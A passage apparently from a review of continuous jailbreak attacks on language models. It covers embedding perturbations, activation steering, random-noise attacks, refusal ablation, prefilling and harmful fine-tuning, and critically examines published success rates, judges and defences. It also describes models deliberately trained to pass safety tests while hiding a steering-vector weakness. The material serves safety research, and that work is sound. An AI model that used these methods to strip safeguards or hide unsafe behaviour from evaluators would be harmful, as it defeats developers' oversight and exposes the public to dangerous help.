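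A server with this option gives its users full continuous access at the input layer. If it runs an unmodified open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model, compute the perturbation locally and submit it to the server. This gains them little, because the downloaded copy would give the same answer without a server logging the request. The attack is more useful when the server has something the attacker lacks, such as private fine-tuning, access to a company's documents, or enough hardware to run a very large model. The operator can record the vectors, filter the replies or switch the option off.

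Research platforms such as Neuronpedia let visitors steer the activations of some open-weight models through a website. The operator decides which changes visitors can make and how large they can be, so access is partial unless the platform lets users set activations freely. People can download most of these models anyway.

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) state in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* that their attack requires only the ability to add random noise to the model's input, not to choose a particular perturbation or know the weights or even the embeddings. They still describe it as currently restricted to open-weight models, which is consistent because ordinary hosted services do not let users add this noise. Adding noise to a picture would not be equivalent, since it changes only the picture's vectors and not the embeddings of the written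 request.

What the attacker needs also depends on the interface. If a service accepts complete embeddings, the attacker needs a copy of the embedding table in order to send the original vectors plus the noise. The attacker needs no part of the model if the service itself adds a customer's noise to the embeddings. Differences between models' embedding spaces would not protect a provider that offered this feature, because random noise is not computed for any particular model.

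### Fine-tuning services

Customers of a fine-tuning service still cannot set embeddings or activations, but they can change the weights by choosing the training examples. The new weights produce different activations for every later request, so a customer can get around the model's refusals without any continuous attack. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents.

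The provider sees the training examples and keeps the resulting model on its computers, so it can screen the data, test the model before the customer uses it, monitor the replies and delete the model later. A customer may disguise harmful examples to get past the screening, but the other safeguards remain. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve platform for this kind of training.

### Stolen and leaked weights

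Hosting a model does not protect it against continuous attacks once someone has copied its weights. Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an early customer's employee had leaked a version of an older Mistral model. In both cases the developer had already sent the weights to outsiders, so these leaks are weak evidence about how easily someone could steal a model that has never left its provider's computers.

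If someone steals a hosted model's weights, the access argument still holds, because the attacker has the weights. But the assumption that the weights stay with the provider is then false, and the provider has no more control over the stolen copy than the developer of an open-weight model has over downloaded copies.

Theft can also make the original service easier to attack, because the attacker can compute an image or recording on the exact model the provider is running instead of relying on transfer from another model. The provider can respond by training the hosted model further. Schaeffer and colleagues made an image for an early version of an open model and tried it on later versions. After two more passes through the training data, the score for harmful replies was about 40%, compared with about 87.5% on the version attacked and 30% without an attack. But an attacker with the old weights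 may be able to compensate by searching for an image that works on several variants of the model.

### Turning vectors back into text

An attacker could also search in continuous space and then replace the vectors with tokens, which anyone can type into a hosted model's ordinary text interface. Carlini and colleagues based their conjecture about better text attacks partly on image results that showed some input vectors could make a model produce harmful output.

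Finding the strings is difficult because replacing each successful vector with a nearby token can destroy the effect. The GBDA attack reduces this problem by searching over probabilities for each token and converting them into tokens at the end, but it succeeded in at most 1% of Carlini and colleagues' tests on Vicuna.

They also checked whether GBDA failed because no solution existed. For GPT-2, a small, old open model, they built test cases in which some string was known to produce the required output. GBDA solved 3.1% of these, and only 9.5% with ten times as many tokens. ARCA, which searches over tokens directly, solved 11.1%, and 30.6% with the extra tokens. The conversion attack was therefore already failing on models whose weights the researchers had, before transfer to a hosted model could become an obstacle.

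These results date from 2023 and come from open models, so they don't measure how often the attacks succeed on hosted ones. The strings found by Zou and colleagues did work on GPT-4, but their method tests actual tokens throughout and never has to convert finished vectors into text. There is still little evidence on how often attacks converted from vectors into text work on hosted models.

Cui and colleagues saw a related effect in images. Shapes resembling written characters appeared when their search favoured images that still worked after being moved, rotated or resized. They argue that these shapes transfer between models because many models learn to read text in images. If they are right, the results of a continuous search transfer better when they contain patterns that many models have learned to recognise, and those patterns may resemble ordinary text.

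### Access and control by interface

In the table, full access means that the attacker can set the vectors at some layer to any values they choose.

| Interface | Continuous access | Provider's remaining means of detection and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | Filters, logs, account closure; can replace or withdraw the model |
| Images | Partial: only vectors that the encoder can produce | The same, plus processing of pictures before the model reads them |
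| Audio | Partial; on some models the sound becomes discrete tokens first | The same, plus processing of recordings and limits on what a voice agent may do |
| Fine-tuning service | None over vectors; indirect influence on the weights | Screening of training data, tests of the new model, monitoring, deletion |
| Server that accepts embeddings | Full at the input, none at inner layers | Logs of the vectors, output filters, account closure; can switch the option off |
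| Service that steers activations | Partial or full, depending on the changes allowed | Limits on the changes, logs, output filters; can switch the feature off |
| Stolen or leaked weights | Full | May detect the theft and request removal of files; no control over existing copies |

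## How well the attacks work on released models

An attacker with full control of a model's embeddings and activations may still get replies of little use. *Soft Prompt Threats*, which Schwinn and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, is the founding study of what attackers get. The models it tested, which include Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and an early Mistral, are now old, and all but one have 7 or 8 billion weights.

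### Optimised embeddings

Schwinn and colleagues took requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and searched separately for vectors to append to each one. They chose the vectors only to make the model's first sentence agree to the request. The model then wrote the next 100 tokens by itself, and a classifier published with HarmBench labeled them harmful or harmless.

The researchers checked the model's reply at 20 points during each search and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. By this rule, the attack succeeded on every request for every model, including the largest, Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

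Two of the models had gone through circuit breaking, a defence meant to withstand such attacks. Three text attacks succeeded on at most 23% of requests against one of them and on none against the other. The embedding attack reached 100% on both, although Schwinn and colleagues gave it ten times as many search steps as on the other models. It took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds on average, while the quickest text attack took more than 200. The comparison may favour the embedding attack, because the paper describes the 20 checks as part of that attack's procedure. One text attack, which needs a template written by hand for each model, also reached 100% on the three models where the researchers could run it.

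Counting any success in 20 has a large effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If 20 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% when each has a 5% chance, and 99% when each has a 20% chance. Successive steps of one search are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide to this study. In an early version of the paper, Schwinn and colleagues measured the effect directly on Llama 2. Their attack had a success rate of 68.5% when they judged only the first reply that opened as intended, and 100% when a success on any attempt counted.

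Counting an attack as successful if any of 20 replies succeeds makes sense for some attackers. Someone running a model at home can retry at almost no cost, and if they want an insult or a false news story, they can tell which reply is best. Someone who wants a technical procedure they don't understand cannot pick the correct version out of 20, so the success rate of a single reply matters more for them.

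In the NeurIPS version, Schwinn and colleagues also fitted a universal perturbation on half of the HarmBench requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on 91.6% of the new requests for Llama-2-7B-chat and on more than 96% for each of the two circuit-breaking models. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful conversations had a success rate of 88.8%.

The 93.6% success rate sometimes quoted for the universal attack comes from the early version, in which the researchers fitted the perturbation on 130 requests from a different set, tested it on the remaining three quarters of that set and judged success by keywords. The two versions' results agree fairly well despite these differences.

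The experiment shows that a single set of vectors, fitted on some requests, removes most of Llama 2's refusals of others. The attack's advantage over fine-tuning is less certain. The gap is 2.8 points, or about three requests if the test half of HarmBench has 100. The fine-tuning figure is 88.8% in both versions of the paper, although the requests and the judge changed, so it may be a coincidence or a number carried over from the earlier test. Both versions describe the attack as needing "significantly less memory", followed by "25%" in brackets, which could mean a quarter of the memory or a quarter less.

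Schwinn and colleagues checked whether the attack ruined the model's writing by measuring the perplexity of its replies, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. Perplexity fell under attack on every model they measured. They took this as a good sign, but repetitive text is also predictable, and they mention that the attack could make the circuit-breaking models repeat one character. They also used a program to score how toxic the replies were. Scores rose clearly on Llama 2 and Mistral, but not on Vicuna. The program mainly detects explicit language, and they warn in the early version of the paper that it often misses subtler harm. Neither measure shows whether instructions in a reply would work.

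An attacked model can also write text attacks. Replacing the optimised vectors with the nearest tokens did not work, so one experiment applied a universal perturbation to Llama 2 and used it to write prompts meant to get past another model's refusals. With 200 candidates for each request, at least one worked for 43.6% of requests. Without the perturbation, Llama 2 generally declined to write such prompts, and none worked. A continuous attack can therefore lead to prompts that anyone can type, but the experiment did not include a hosted model.

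### Knowledge that training was meant to remove

The Harry Potter experiment is one of the few whose answers the researchers could check. Its most often quoted result is that attacks raised the share of correct answers from 3.6% to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%. These numbers appear in both versions of the paper, but they do not come from the same kind of test.

| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
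|---|---|
| Original model, one reply | 34.5% |
| Model after forgetting, one reply | 3.6% |
| After forgetting, 100 sampled replies, no attack | 27.8% |
| After forgetting, best attack, normal output only | 25.5% |
| After forgetting, best attack, output of every layer | 30.9% |
| After forgetting, attack combined with repeated sampling | 38.2% |

Schwinn and colleagues got 30.9% by turning the activations of every layer into text, as well as reading the model's normal output, and counting an answer as correct if the right keyword appeared in any layer at any point they checked. The best score from the normal output alone was 25.5%, according to the early version of the paper. This is slightly below what the same model scored without an attack when they asked it each question 100 times. The attack combined with repeated sampling beat the original model's score, but that comparison is misleading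 because it compares many tries with one.

Some of the correct answers are hard to use. In examples from Schwinn and colleagues, the attacked model plainly names Harry Potter's godfather and two best friends. Asked to name the three-headed dog, it produces a string of emojis, contradicts itself about which book the dog is in, and only then gives "Fluffy". The keyword rule counts this as correct, but a reader who didn't already know the answer might be unsure.

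Still, the unattacked model called the two friends Sarah and Tom, so the attack brought back something that unlearning had hidden. It also did better than two existing methods for reading hidden knowledge from a model's inner layers, which scored 7.2% and 9.0%. But repeated sampling also recovered much of the knowledge, so the experiment is only weak evidence that an attacker needs to attack the embeddings to reach it.

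In the same study, Schwinn and colleagues tested two more models that had learned facts about invented people and then unlearned some of those facts. They scored the replies by how many words they shared with the correct answers. The models scored 0.28 and 0.26 on ordinary questions, and both scored at least 0.49 under attack. A perturbation fitted on a quarter of the questions worked about as well on the rest.

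In a last experiment, the researchers tried to extract training text from Llama 3. They fitted a universal perturbation on 527 pairs of neighbouring sentences from the first Harry Potter book and tested it on 100 others. Word overlap with the true next sentence rose from 0.11 to 0.22. They call this extraction of training data, but the perturbation may simply have made the chat model write like a children's novel instead of an assistant. That would raise the overlap even if the model had memorised none of the test sentences. Testing the same perturbation on a similar book the model had never seen would help to separate the two explanations.

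### Changes at inner layers

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, tested how well a latent-space attack works when its direction is random. They added a random vector to the activations at one layer before the model produced each token, and repeated the test at every layer. They used 100 harmful requests and 12 open-weight models. The main results cover eight of the models, and the other four are trained to reason before answering.

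On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random changes succeeded on 96% of requests, counting a request if the attack worked at any of the model's 32 layers. At the most vulnerable layer, the success rate was 41%. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the two rates were 89% and 45%. The rate at the most vulnerable layer is more informative, because the combined rate can be high even when the rate at each layer is low. If the layers were independent, an average success rate of 10% per layer would give 97% over 32 layers. The true average must be higher than 10%, because the same requests tend to succeed at several layers.

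The best-layer rate depends on which random vectors are drawn. When Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three different sets of vectors, the rate was 42%, 56% and 65%. The any-layer rate varied much less, between 92% and 98%, as expected for a measure already near its maximum.

In a second version of the attack, Gu and colleagues used the gradient to choose a direction of change that made a harmful reply more probable. Success at the best layer rose to 82% on the Llama model and 74% on the Qwen model. These are the study's strongest results because they do not depend on adding up attempts across layers.

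Gu and colleagues conclude that safety training changes what a model outputs without making its inner layers stable. They call the attack's changes to the activations minor, but the changes are large compared with the activations themselves. The random version therefore mainly shows that a heavy disturbance can break refusal while leaving the model able to write. When they collected successful attacks into a benchmark, they also limited each reply to 50 tokens, which is too few for detailed instructions. One printed reply is a single sentence that announces a guide but contains no steps.

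In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could pass ordinary safety tests and still be easy to break by changing its activations. They trained each of three small chat models, with 2 to 3 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply when someone added a particular vector to the activations at a middle layer. The vector was a small fraction of the size of the activations.

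The altered models passed the ordinary tests. They complied with direct requests for harmful help no more often than the originals did. A classifier trained on the original models' activations to tell refusals from compliance gave nearly the same scores for the altered models as for the originals. Prompts that wrap a request in a simple trick worked more often on one altered model and less often on another, but with only 15 such prompts, these differences could be due to chance.

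Jiang and colleagues then searched for a small harmful change at the same layer without using the vector they had trained on:

| Starting model | Success on the original | Success on the altered version | Random change, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 82% | 7% |

Each rate comes from 100 requests with one reply each, so repeated attempts do not inflate it. Random changes of the same size as the optimised ones almost never worked, so the attacks depended on the direction of the change and not just its size. The original Qwen model complied with nearly half of the requests, so its safeguards were already fairly weak before the attack.

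Attackers could also exploit the hidden weakness without editing activations. A text attack succeeded on 52% of 25 requests to the altered Llama model, compared with 16% on the original. The exact rates are uncertain with so few requests, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A provider that hosted such a model behind a text-only service could therefore also be vulnerable.

Jiang and colleagues call their models an existence proof and do not claim that ordinary training produces anything like them. They also ran the tests on five released models, using 60 requests for each:

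| Released model | Plain request | Optimised small change | Random small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR (circuit breaking) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15% | 23% | 15% |
| Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B (safety training undone) | 73% | 92% | 87% |

Small optimised changes did almost nothing to three of the four models with safety training, and the effect on the fourth, Qwen2.5, could be due to chance. In a different test, pushing Qwen2.5's activations along its refusal direction had a clear effect. The model complied with 16 of the 60 requests, compared with 8 for a random push.

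These low numbers come from a much weaker attack than the one in *Soft Prompt Threats*. Both studies attacked the same circuit-breaking version of Llama 3, which Schwinn and colleagues broke on every request and Jiang and colleagues on none of 60. Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on the size of the change, used a long search and gave each request 20 chances. Jiang and colleagues allowed only a small change at one layer, searched briefly and judged one reply, so a model that resists their attack may still have no defence against the stronger one. Anyone who holds the weights can make the change as large as they like, so the result of Schwinn and colleagues is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. Small changes are more useful for comparing models, because an attack that always succeeds cannot show which model is more robust.

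### Random noise without gradients

In October 2026, Dubey and colleagues reported a random-noise attack in which the attacker keeps drawing fresh noise until the model gives a harmful answer, with no need to search for a direction. They tested it on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench and six open-weight models with between 1.5 and 9 billion weights. It succeeded on every request for every model.

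| Model | Plain requests | Best rival attack | Noise, first 20 attempts | Most attempts any request needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 92% | 100% | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 96% | 93% | 160 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 96% | 100% | 14 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 93% | 100% | 8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 95% | 100% | 12 |

The result means little for two of the six models. SmolLM3 and Mistral already complied with 97% and 99% of plain requests, as Dubey and colleagues point out, so the attack had almost no refusals to remove. GLM-4 already complied with more than half of them.

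The noise's perfect score on Qwen2.5 depends on extra attempts. Within 20 attempts, the noise succeeded on 93% of requests, while three of the rival methods reached 94%, 95% and 96%. The remaining seven requests took up to 160 attempts. A request with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 33% chance of success within 20 attempts and a 96% chance within 160, so an attack with no limit on attempts will eventually succeed on any request it can sometimes break. Dubey and colleagues observed that extra attempts did not help the rival methods, because they usually produced the same kind of reply every time. This is an advantage of the noise, but the headline comparison still gives it an open-ended number of attempts and the rivals only 20.

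The result on Llama-3.1 is much stronger. Plain requests also had 20 attempts, according to the paper, and succeeded only 8% of the time, so repetition alone does not explain the attack's success. With noise, the first harmful answer came after 1.8 attempts on average. That implies an average success rate of roughly 55% or more per attempt, far above the 5% or 20% at which counting any success in 20 attempts would make the attack look more effective than it is. The averages were similar for Phi-4-mini (1.7 attempts) and GLM-4 (1.4), but Qwen2.5 took nine.

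The comparison may understate how well the rival methods work. On Mistral, plain requests with no attack scored 99%, but all five rival methods scored lower, and the embedding attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* scored only 70%. Either the attacks damaged the model's answers or their settings did not suit the model. *Soft Prompt Threats* reported 100% for its attack on a Mistral model, though with different requests and a different judge.

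Dubey and colleagues tuned the noise level for each model on a small sample of unsafe requests, and they do not report keeping that sample separate from the 100 test requests. Any overlap probably did not inflate the results much, because they chose only one number per model. An attacker has to repeat the tuning for every new model.

On one data-centre GPU, the noise attack typically produced a harmful answer in less than a minute. The best rival overall, a form of refusal ablation, took about ten times as long, but most of that time went on preparation that the attacker does only once for each model. After that, it was about as fast as the noise attack, so an attacker who wants hundreds of answers saves very little time by using noise.

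Some of the successful jailbreaks are also less alarming than they sound. Dubey and colleagues list eight cases in which only the noise attack worked on a particular model. Seven involve requests for medical treatment plans or for a program that recommends investments. JailbreakBench includes such requests because bad advice can hurt people who rely on it, but an answer doesn't show that the model released dangerous knowledge, and a sound answer may do no harm.

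They also name two more serious requests, one for harassment and one for help with violence, and say that every other method failed on both for every model. This contradicts their own results, in which the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues succeeded on all 100 requests for SmolLM3.

If random noise is enough to stop some models from refusing, a developer cannot protect those models by making gradients harder to use. But the results differ so much between the six small models tested that they are a weak basis for a general rule.

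### Errors by the judges

All these rates depend on how replies were judged harmful. The simplest method is to check each reply against a list of phrases. In the early version of *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a set of refusal phrases, such as "Sorry". They noted that this method can count nonsense as a success because it contains no apology, and can miss a harmful answer that begins with one. For the final version they replaced the list with the HarmBench classifier.

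Language models are better judges but still unreliable. Gu and colleagues had people label 100 replies and compared three models' labels with theirs. QwQ-32B, the model they chose as their judge, agreed with the people on 79% of replies, DeepSeek-v3 on 69% and GPT-4 on 62%. Gu and colleagues don't report how many disagreements were false alarms and how many were missed successes, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

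A judge's false positives inflate the success rate especially when one reply judged harmful is enough to count as a success. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as harmful, this adds at most two points to the success rate when there is one reply per request. But if the attacker gets a harmless reply from each of 32 layers and the judge's mistakes are independent, 48% of requests will be wrongly counted as successes. The any-layer rates in the study by Gu and colleagues are therefore much more sensitive to judge error than their best-layer rates.

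Some evidence suggests the problem was not severe in practice. When Gu and colleagues sent plain requests to chat models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same judge labeled very few replies harmful, so it rarely mistook an ordinary refusal for compliance. They also instructed it to treat irrelevant or nonsensical replies as safe. But attacked models write stranger text than unattacked ones, and the judge may be less accurate on replies that begin to comply and then become incoherent.

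Testing random changes as a control helps to show whether a classifier is mistaking damaged text for harmful text. Jiang and colleagues used the same classifier to judge optimised changes and random changes of equal size. If it often made this mistake, the random changes should also have scored highly. They scored 0% on the altered Gemma model and 1% on the altered Llama model, so the mistake is unlikely to explain the optimised changes' success rates of 54% and 86%. The control does not show whether the classifier is fooled by replies that sound compliant but have no useful content, because random changes rarely produce such replies.

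Dubey and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as their judge, then read every reply it had marked as unsafe. This is the most thorough check in any of these studies and should have removed most obvious false alarms. But they defined success broadly, counting replies that only partly fulfilled the request and replies that repeated the same harmful content in a loop. A stricter definition could give a much lower success rate for the same replies.

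### Usefulness and model size

A judge can decide that a reply is harmful without knowing whether it is correct, and none of these studies had experts check the harmful answers. Correctness matters little for propaganda or harassment, because the text itself does the harm. A false chemical procedure or a program that doesn't run is much less useful, though it may still be dangerous to anyone who tries it.

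The forgetting experiments avoid this problem because their questions have known answers, and they show that attacks on embeddings can bring out correct facts. Those facts concern novels and invented people, though, and the experiments do not show that a model under attack can plan a long technical task without mistakes. Noise or a forced opening might well make it worse at such tasks. To test this, researchers would need to give the model difficult but harmless work with and without the attack and compare the results. They would also need to ask it questions on dangerous subjects that were not part of the search.

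The other large gap is that these studies include none of the largest open-weight models of 2026. The biggest models tested have about 70 billion weights, fewer than even gpt-oss-120b. Schwinn and colleagues tested one of that size and Gu and colleagues another, while the largest model Dubey and colleagues tested has 9 billion.

The success on Llama-3-70B suggests that size alone does not stop an attack on embeddings. The noise attack needs only enough hardware to run the model. Attacks that use gradients need more memory, and a home computer may not have enough for the largest models. Gu and colleagues used one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory for most of their attacks but needed four for the 70-billion-weight model.

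Newer models may also behave differently because many write out long reasoning before they answer. This gives a model that begins by agreeing more chance to reconsider, although an attacker who controls the activations can keep interfering while it reasons. Gu and colleagues attacked four reasoning models, but their results do not establish whether reasoning makes the attacks less effective, because the models have only 1.5 to 14 billion weights and complied with harmful requests more often than expected even before any attack.

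The missing tests on large models matter most for judging the danger, because those models contain more knowledge. A model with 1.5 billion weights that answers every request in JailbreakBench may provide little that a search engine wouldn't. The same success rate on a far more capable model could be much more serious, unless its developer kept dangerous material out of the training data.

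## Comparison with fine-tuning and other ways to remove safeguards

Someone who holds a model's weights can get past its refusals without a continuous attack. The main alternatives are:

- Fine-tuning, in which the attacker trains the model to comply, usually on examples of harmful requests and answers. A cheap form called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones.
- Refusal ablation, which removes the component of the activations linked to refusing.
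- Pruning, which deletes the weights that contribute least to the output. Companies prune models to make them smaller, but pruning can also weaken safety training.
- Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, usually an agreement to help, and lets the model continue.

Refusal ablation is a latent-space attack if the attacker removes the refusal component from the activations while the model runs. Editing the weights once has much the same effect, but that is tampering, not a continuous attack. Prefilling the start of the model's answer is a text attack, because the attacker chooses only tokens. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) notes that open-weight models support prefilling natively. A hosted service can refuse to accept a partly written answer.

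### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues compared continuous attacks with several of these alternatives on their 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions from successive stages of each of eight unlearning methods and added one published by other researchers. They tried five text attacks and six tampering attacks on each version. The tampering attacks were optimised changes to the embeddings, optimised changes to the activations of an inner layer, pruning, fine-tuning on harmless general text, and two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one with LoRA and one that adjusts every weight.

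Unlearning is only worth having if the model stays useful, so Che and colleagues scored each version on both counts:

$$S = \frac{(B_0 - B) - (U_0 - U)}{B_0 - B_{\text{guess}}}$$

Here $B_0$ and $B$ are the accuracies on WMDP-Bio before and after unlearning, $U_0$ and $U$ are the corresponding weighted averages of three general tests, and $B_{\text{guess}}$ is the accuracy of guessing, about 0.25. A score of 1 means that the model can only guess on the hazardous biology questions and that its general average has not fallen. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.42 but also lowered the general average by 0.38, so it scored 0.09.

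Six of the eight unlearning methods scored between 0.73 and 0.96. Against these six, the best text attack raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio only to between 0.28 and 0.39, while the best tampering attack raised it to between 0.57 and 0.71. The model's accuracy before unlearning was 0.70. The stronger of the two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 versions.

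Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning for at most 16 steps, on at most 128 examples, undid every method that kept the model useful. Their appendix lists some runs with 400 examples and up to 50 steps, so these limits may not apply to every run. A single step of training on 64 passages raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

According to the appendix, those 64 passages came from biology papers without hazardous content. So few harmless passages could hardly have taught the model the answers to an exam on hazardous biology. The knowledge must still have been in the weights. An attacker may therefore not need dangerous documents to undo this kind of unlearning.

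Fine-tuning also took less computation. It used at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes, or 50 of each if the appendix is right, while the continuous attacks used 600 of each. The difference could be smaller than these counts suggest, because one fine-tuning pass can cover many passages and Che and colleagues warn that some passes take more computation than others. Even so, fine-tuning recovered more of the suppressed biology knowledge, so someone who wanted it had little reason to search for a perturbation.

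### Using tampering to predict text attacks

Continuous attacks may be more useful to evaluators than to attackers. Che and colleagues borrow the engineering principle that a building should withstand several times the load its designers expect. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can attack a hosted model's activations, which its customers cannot access, to estimate how well the model would resist text attacks that nobody has invented yet.

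Among the 65 model versions, those more vulnerable to pruning, harmless fine-tuning or continuous attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well all 11 attacks worked. The largest factor separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks, so this fine-tuning worked on a somewhat different set of models. Most of the 65 versions are successive stages of the same eight training runs, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 65 independent versions.

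Che and colleagues also used text attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private. The researchers who built the defended models had no access to these attacks, which made them a better stand-in for an unforeseen threat. Correlations with the success of these attacks were weaker than for the public text attacks, though still clear for pruning and harmless fine-tuning. Che and colleagues do not claim a clear correlation for embedding or latent-space attacks. The stronger fine-tuning attack matched or beat the private attacks on 60 of the 65 versions, and the public ones on 64.

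The results were weaker still on the institute's own biology test. Once the researchers controlled for the models' ordinary WMDP-Bio scores, success in recovering WMDP-Bio answers was a poor predictor of performance on that test. Tampering with a model may help predict the results of other attacks on the same task without showing how the model will perform on a different one.

Che and colleagues also predicted how well the best text attack would work on model versions made with an unlearning method they had not used to fit the prediction. With four attacks as inputs, including tampering results raised the reported correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. If those figures are correlations, the share of variation explained rose from 59% to 69%. The appendix calls the measure $R^2$, which would mean a smaller rise, from 77% to 83%. The most accurate set of three inputs combined an embedding attack with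 two text attacks. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions of how well the average text attack would work.

### Refusals across 21 models

Che and colleagues repeated their comparison for refusal, using nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five text attacks on eight of them. The exception was a version already trained to comply with everything.

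Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested more models in *TamperBench*, a shared set of tampering attacks and tests. They ran eight kinds of fine-tuning and one embedding attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five with added defences. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 out of 1 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack.

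A form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with requests that have a particular framing, had the highest severity score on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Fine-tuning on plain harmful examples averaged 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it used LoRA, so the choice of method made little difference.

Hossain and colleagues describe the embedding attack's effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights as comparatively mild, but their comparison favored fine-tuning. Each fine-tuning attack had 40 runs in which to find good settings. The embedding attack used one fixed group of settings, taken from earlier research, because each run took about seven or eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The fine-tuning attacks still used more compute overall, since 40 fine-tuning runs take as much as five or six embedding runs.

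The result also differs from *Soft Prompt Threats*, where a universal embedding attack on Llama 2 did about as well as fine-tuning. Scoring may explain part of the difference. StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing replies, while the earlier study used a classifier that judged only whether a reply was harmful, and it counted a success at any point in a search. An embedding attack that often produces weak but harmful answers would score much higher under the earlier method.

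Limiting how much ability a model could lose makes the fine-tuning results more convincing. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. A model that weakened may agree to every request but give little useful help. The attacks remained severe with the limit, so an attacker who tests the results can remove refusals without ruining the model.

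Small models can appear resistant to tampering because they know less. Under malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two refused at about the same rate, but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and less convincing.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a few tests on larger models. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, both higher than the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. These results are preliminary and cover one or two attacks, but they don't suggest that larger models are better protected against fine-tuning.

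The exact scores depend on which model grades the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and 0.76 with a smaller model trained for grading. The broad pattern was similar with both.

In February 2026, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) wrote in the abstract of *TamperBench* that a method called Triplet had emerged as a leading defence. But the later version, prepared for a conference in August, concludes that current defences largely fail. In that version, the model protected by Triplet, listed as CRL, averages 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model.

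Fine-tuning on harmless text also made the models more harmful while barely reducing their ability. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Optimised embedding attacks do not pose this risk, because computing an adversarial perturbation is a deliberate act.

### Safeguards built to resist fine-tuning

A developer might try to make refusals survive fine-tuning if that is the usual way to remove them. TAR, which also has a version for refusals, trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. SEAM trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether attackers could bypass these safeguards with prefilling or refusal ablation. They made the ablation permanent by editing the weights.

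They tried 96 versions of the edit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted a request as successful if any version worked. They also picked a single version in advance, using a separate set of requests. BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench are the three sets of harmful requests in their results:

| Safeguard and requests | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation, any of 96 versions | Ablation, one chosen version |
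|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2% | 6% | 73% | 58% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0% | 7% | 96% | 84% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1% | 10% | 93% | 8% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 9% | 26% | 6% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 4% | 13% | 62% or 68% | 30% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 29% | 27% | 33% or 77% | 40% |

Ablation clearly defeated SEAM. Counting a request as successful if any of 96 edited versions succeeded overstates how well one version would do, but a single chosen version still succeeded on most requests in two of the three sets. On HarmBench, the chosen version succeeded on only 8% of requests, but trying five chosen versions raised this to 90%. A version drawn at random succeeded on only 4% or 5% of requests, so the attacker needs to test a few versions before choosing one.

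The results for TAR are harder to interpret. Kuo and colleagues give two different figures for the full search on each of two sets. The lower HarmBench figure, 33%, cannot come from the same experiment as the 40% for a single chosen version, because a search over all versions should do at least as well as one of them. TAR also allowed 29% of HarmBench requests without any attack.

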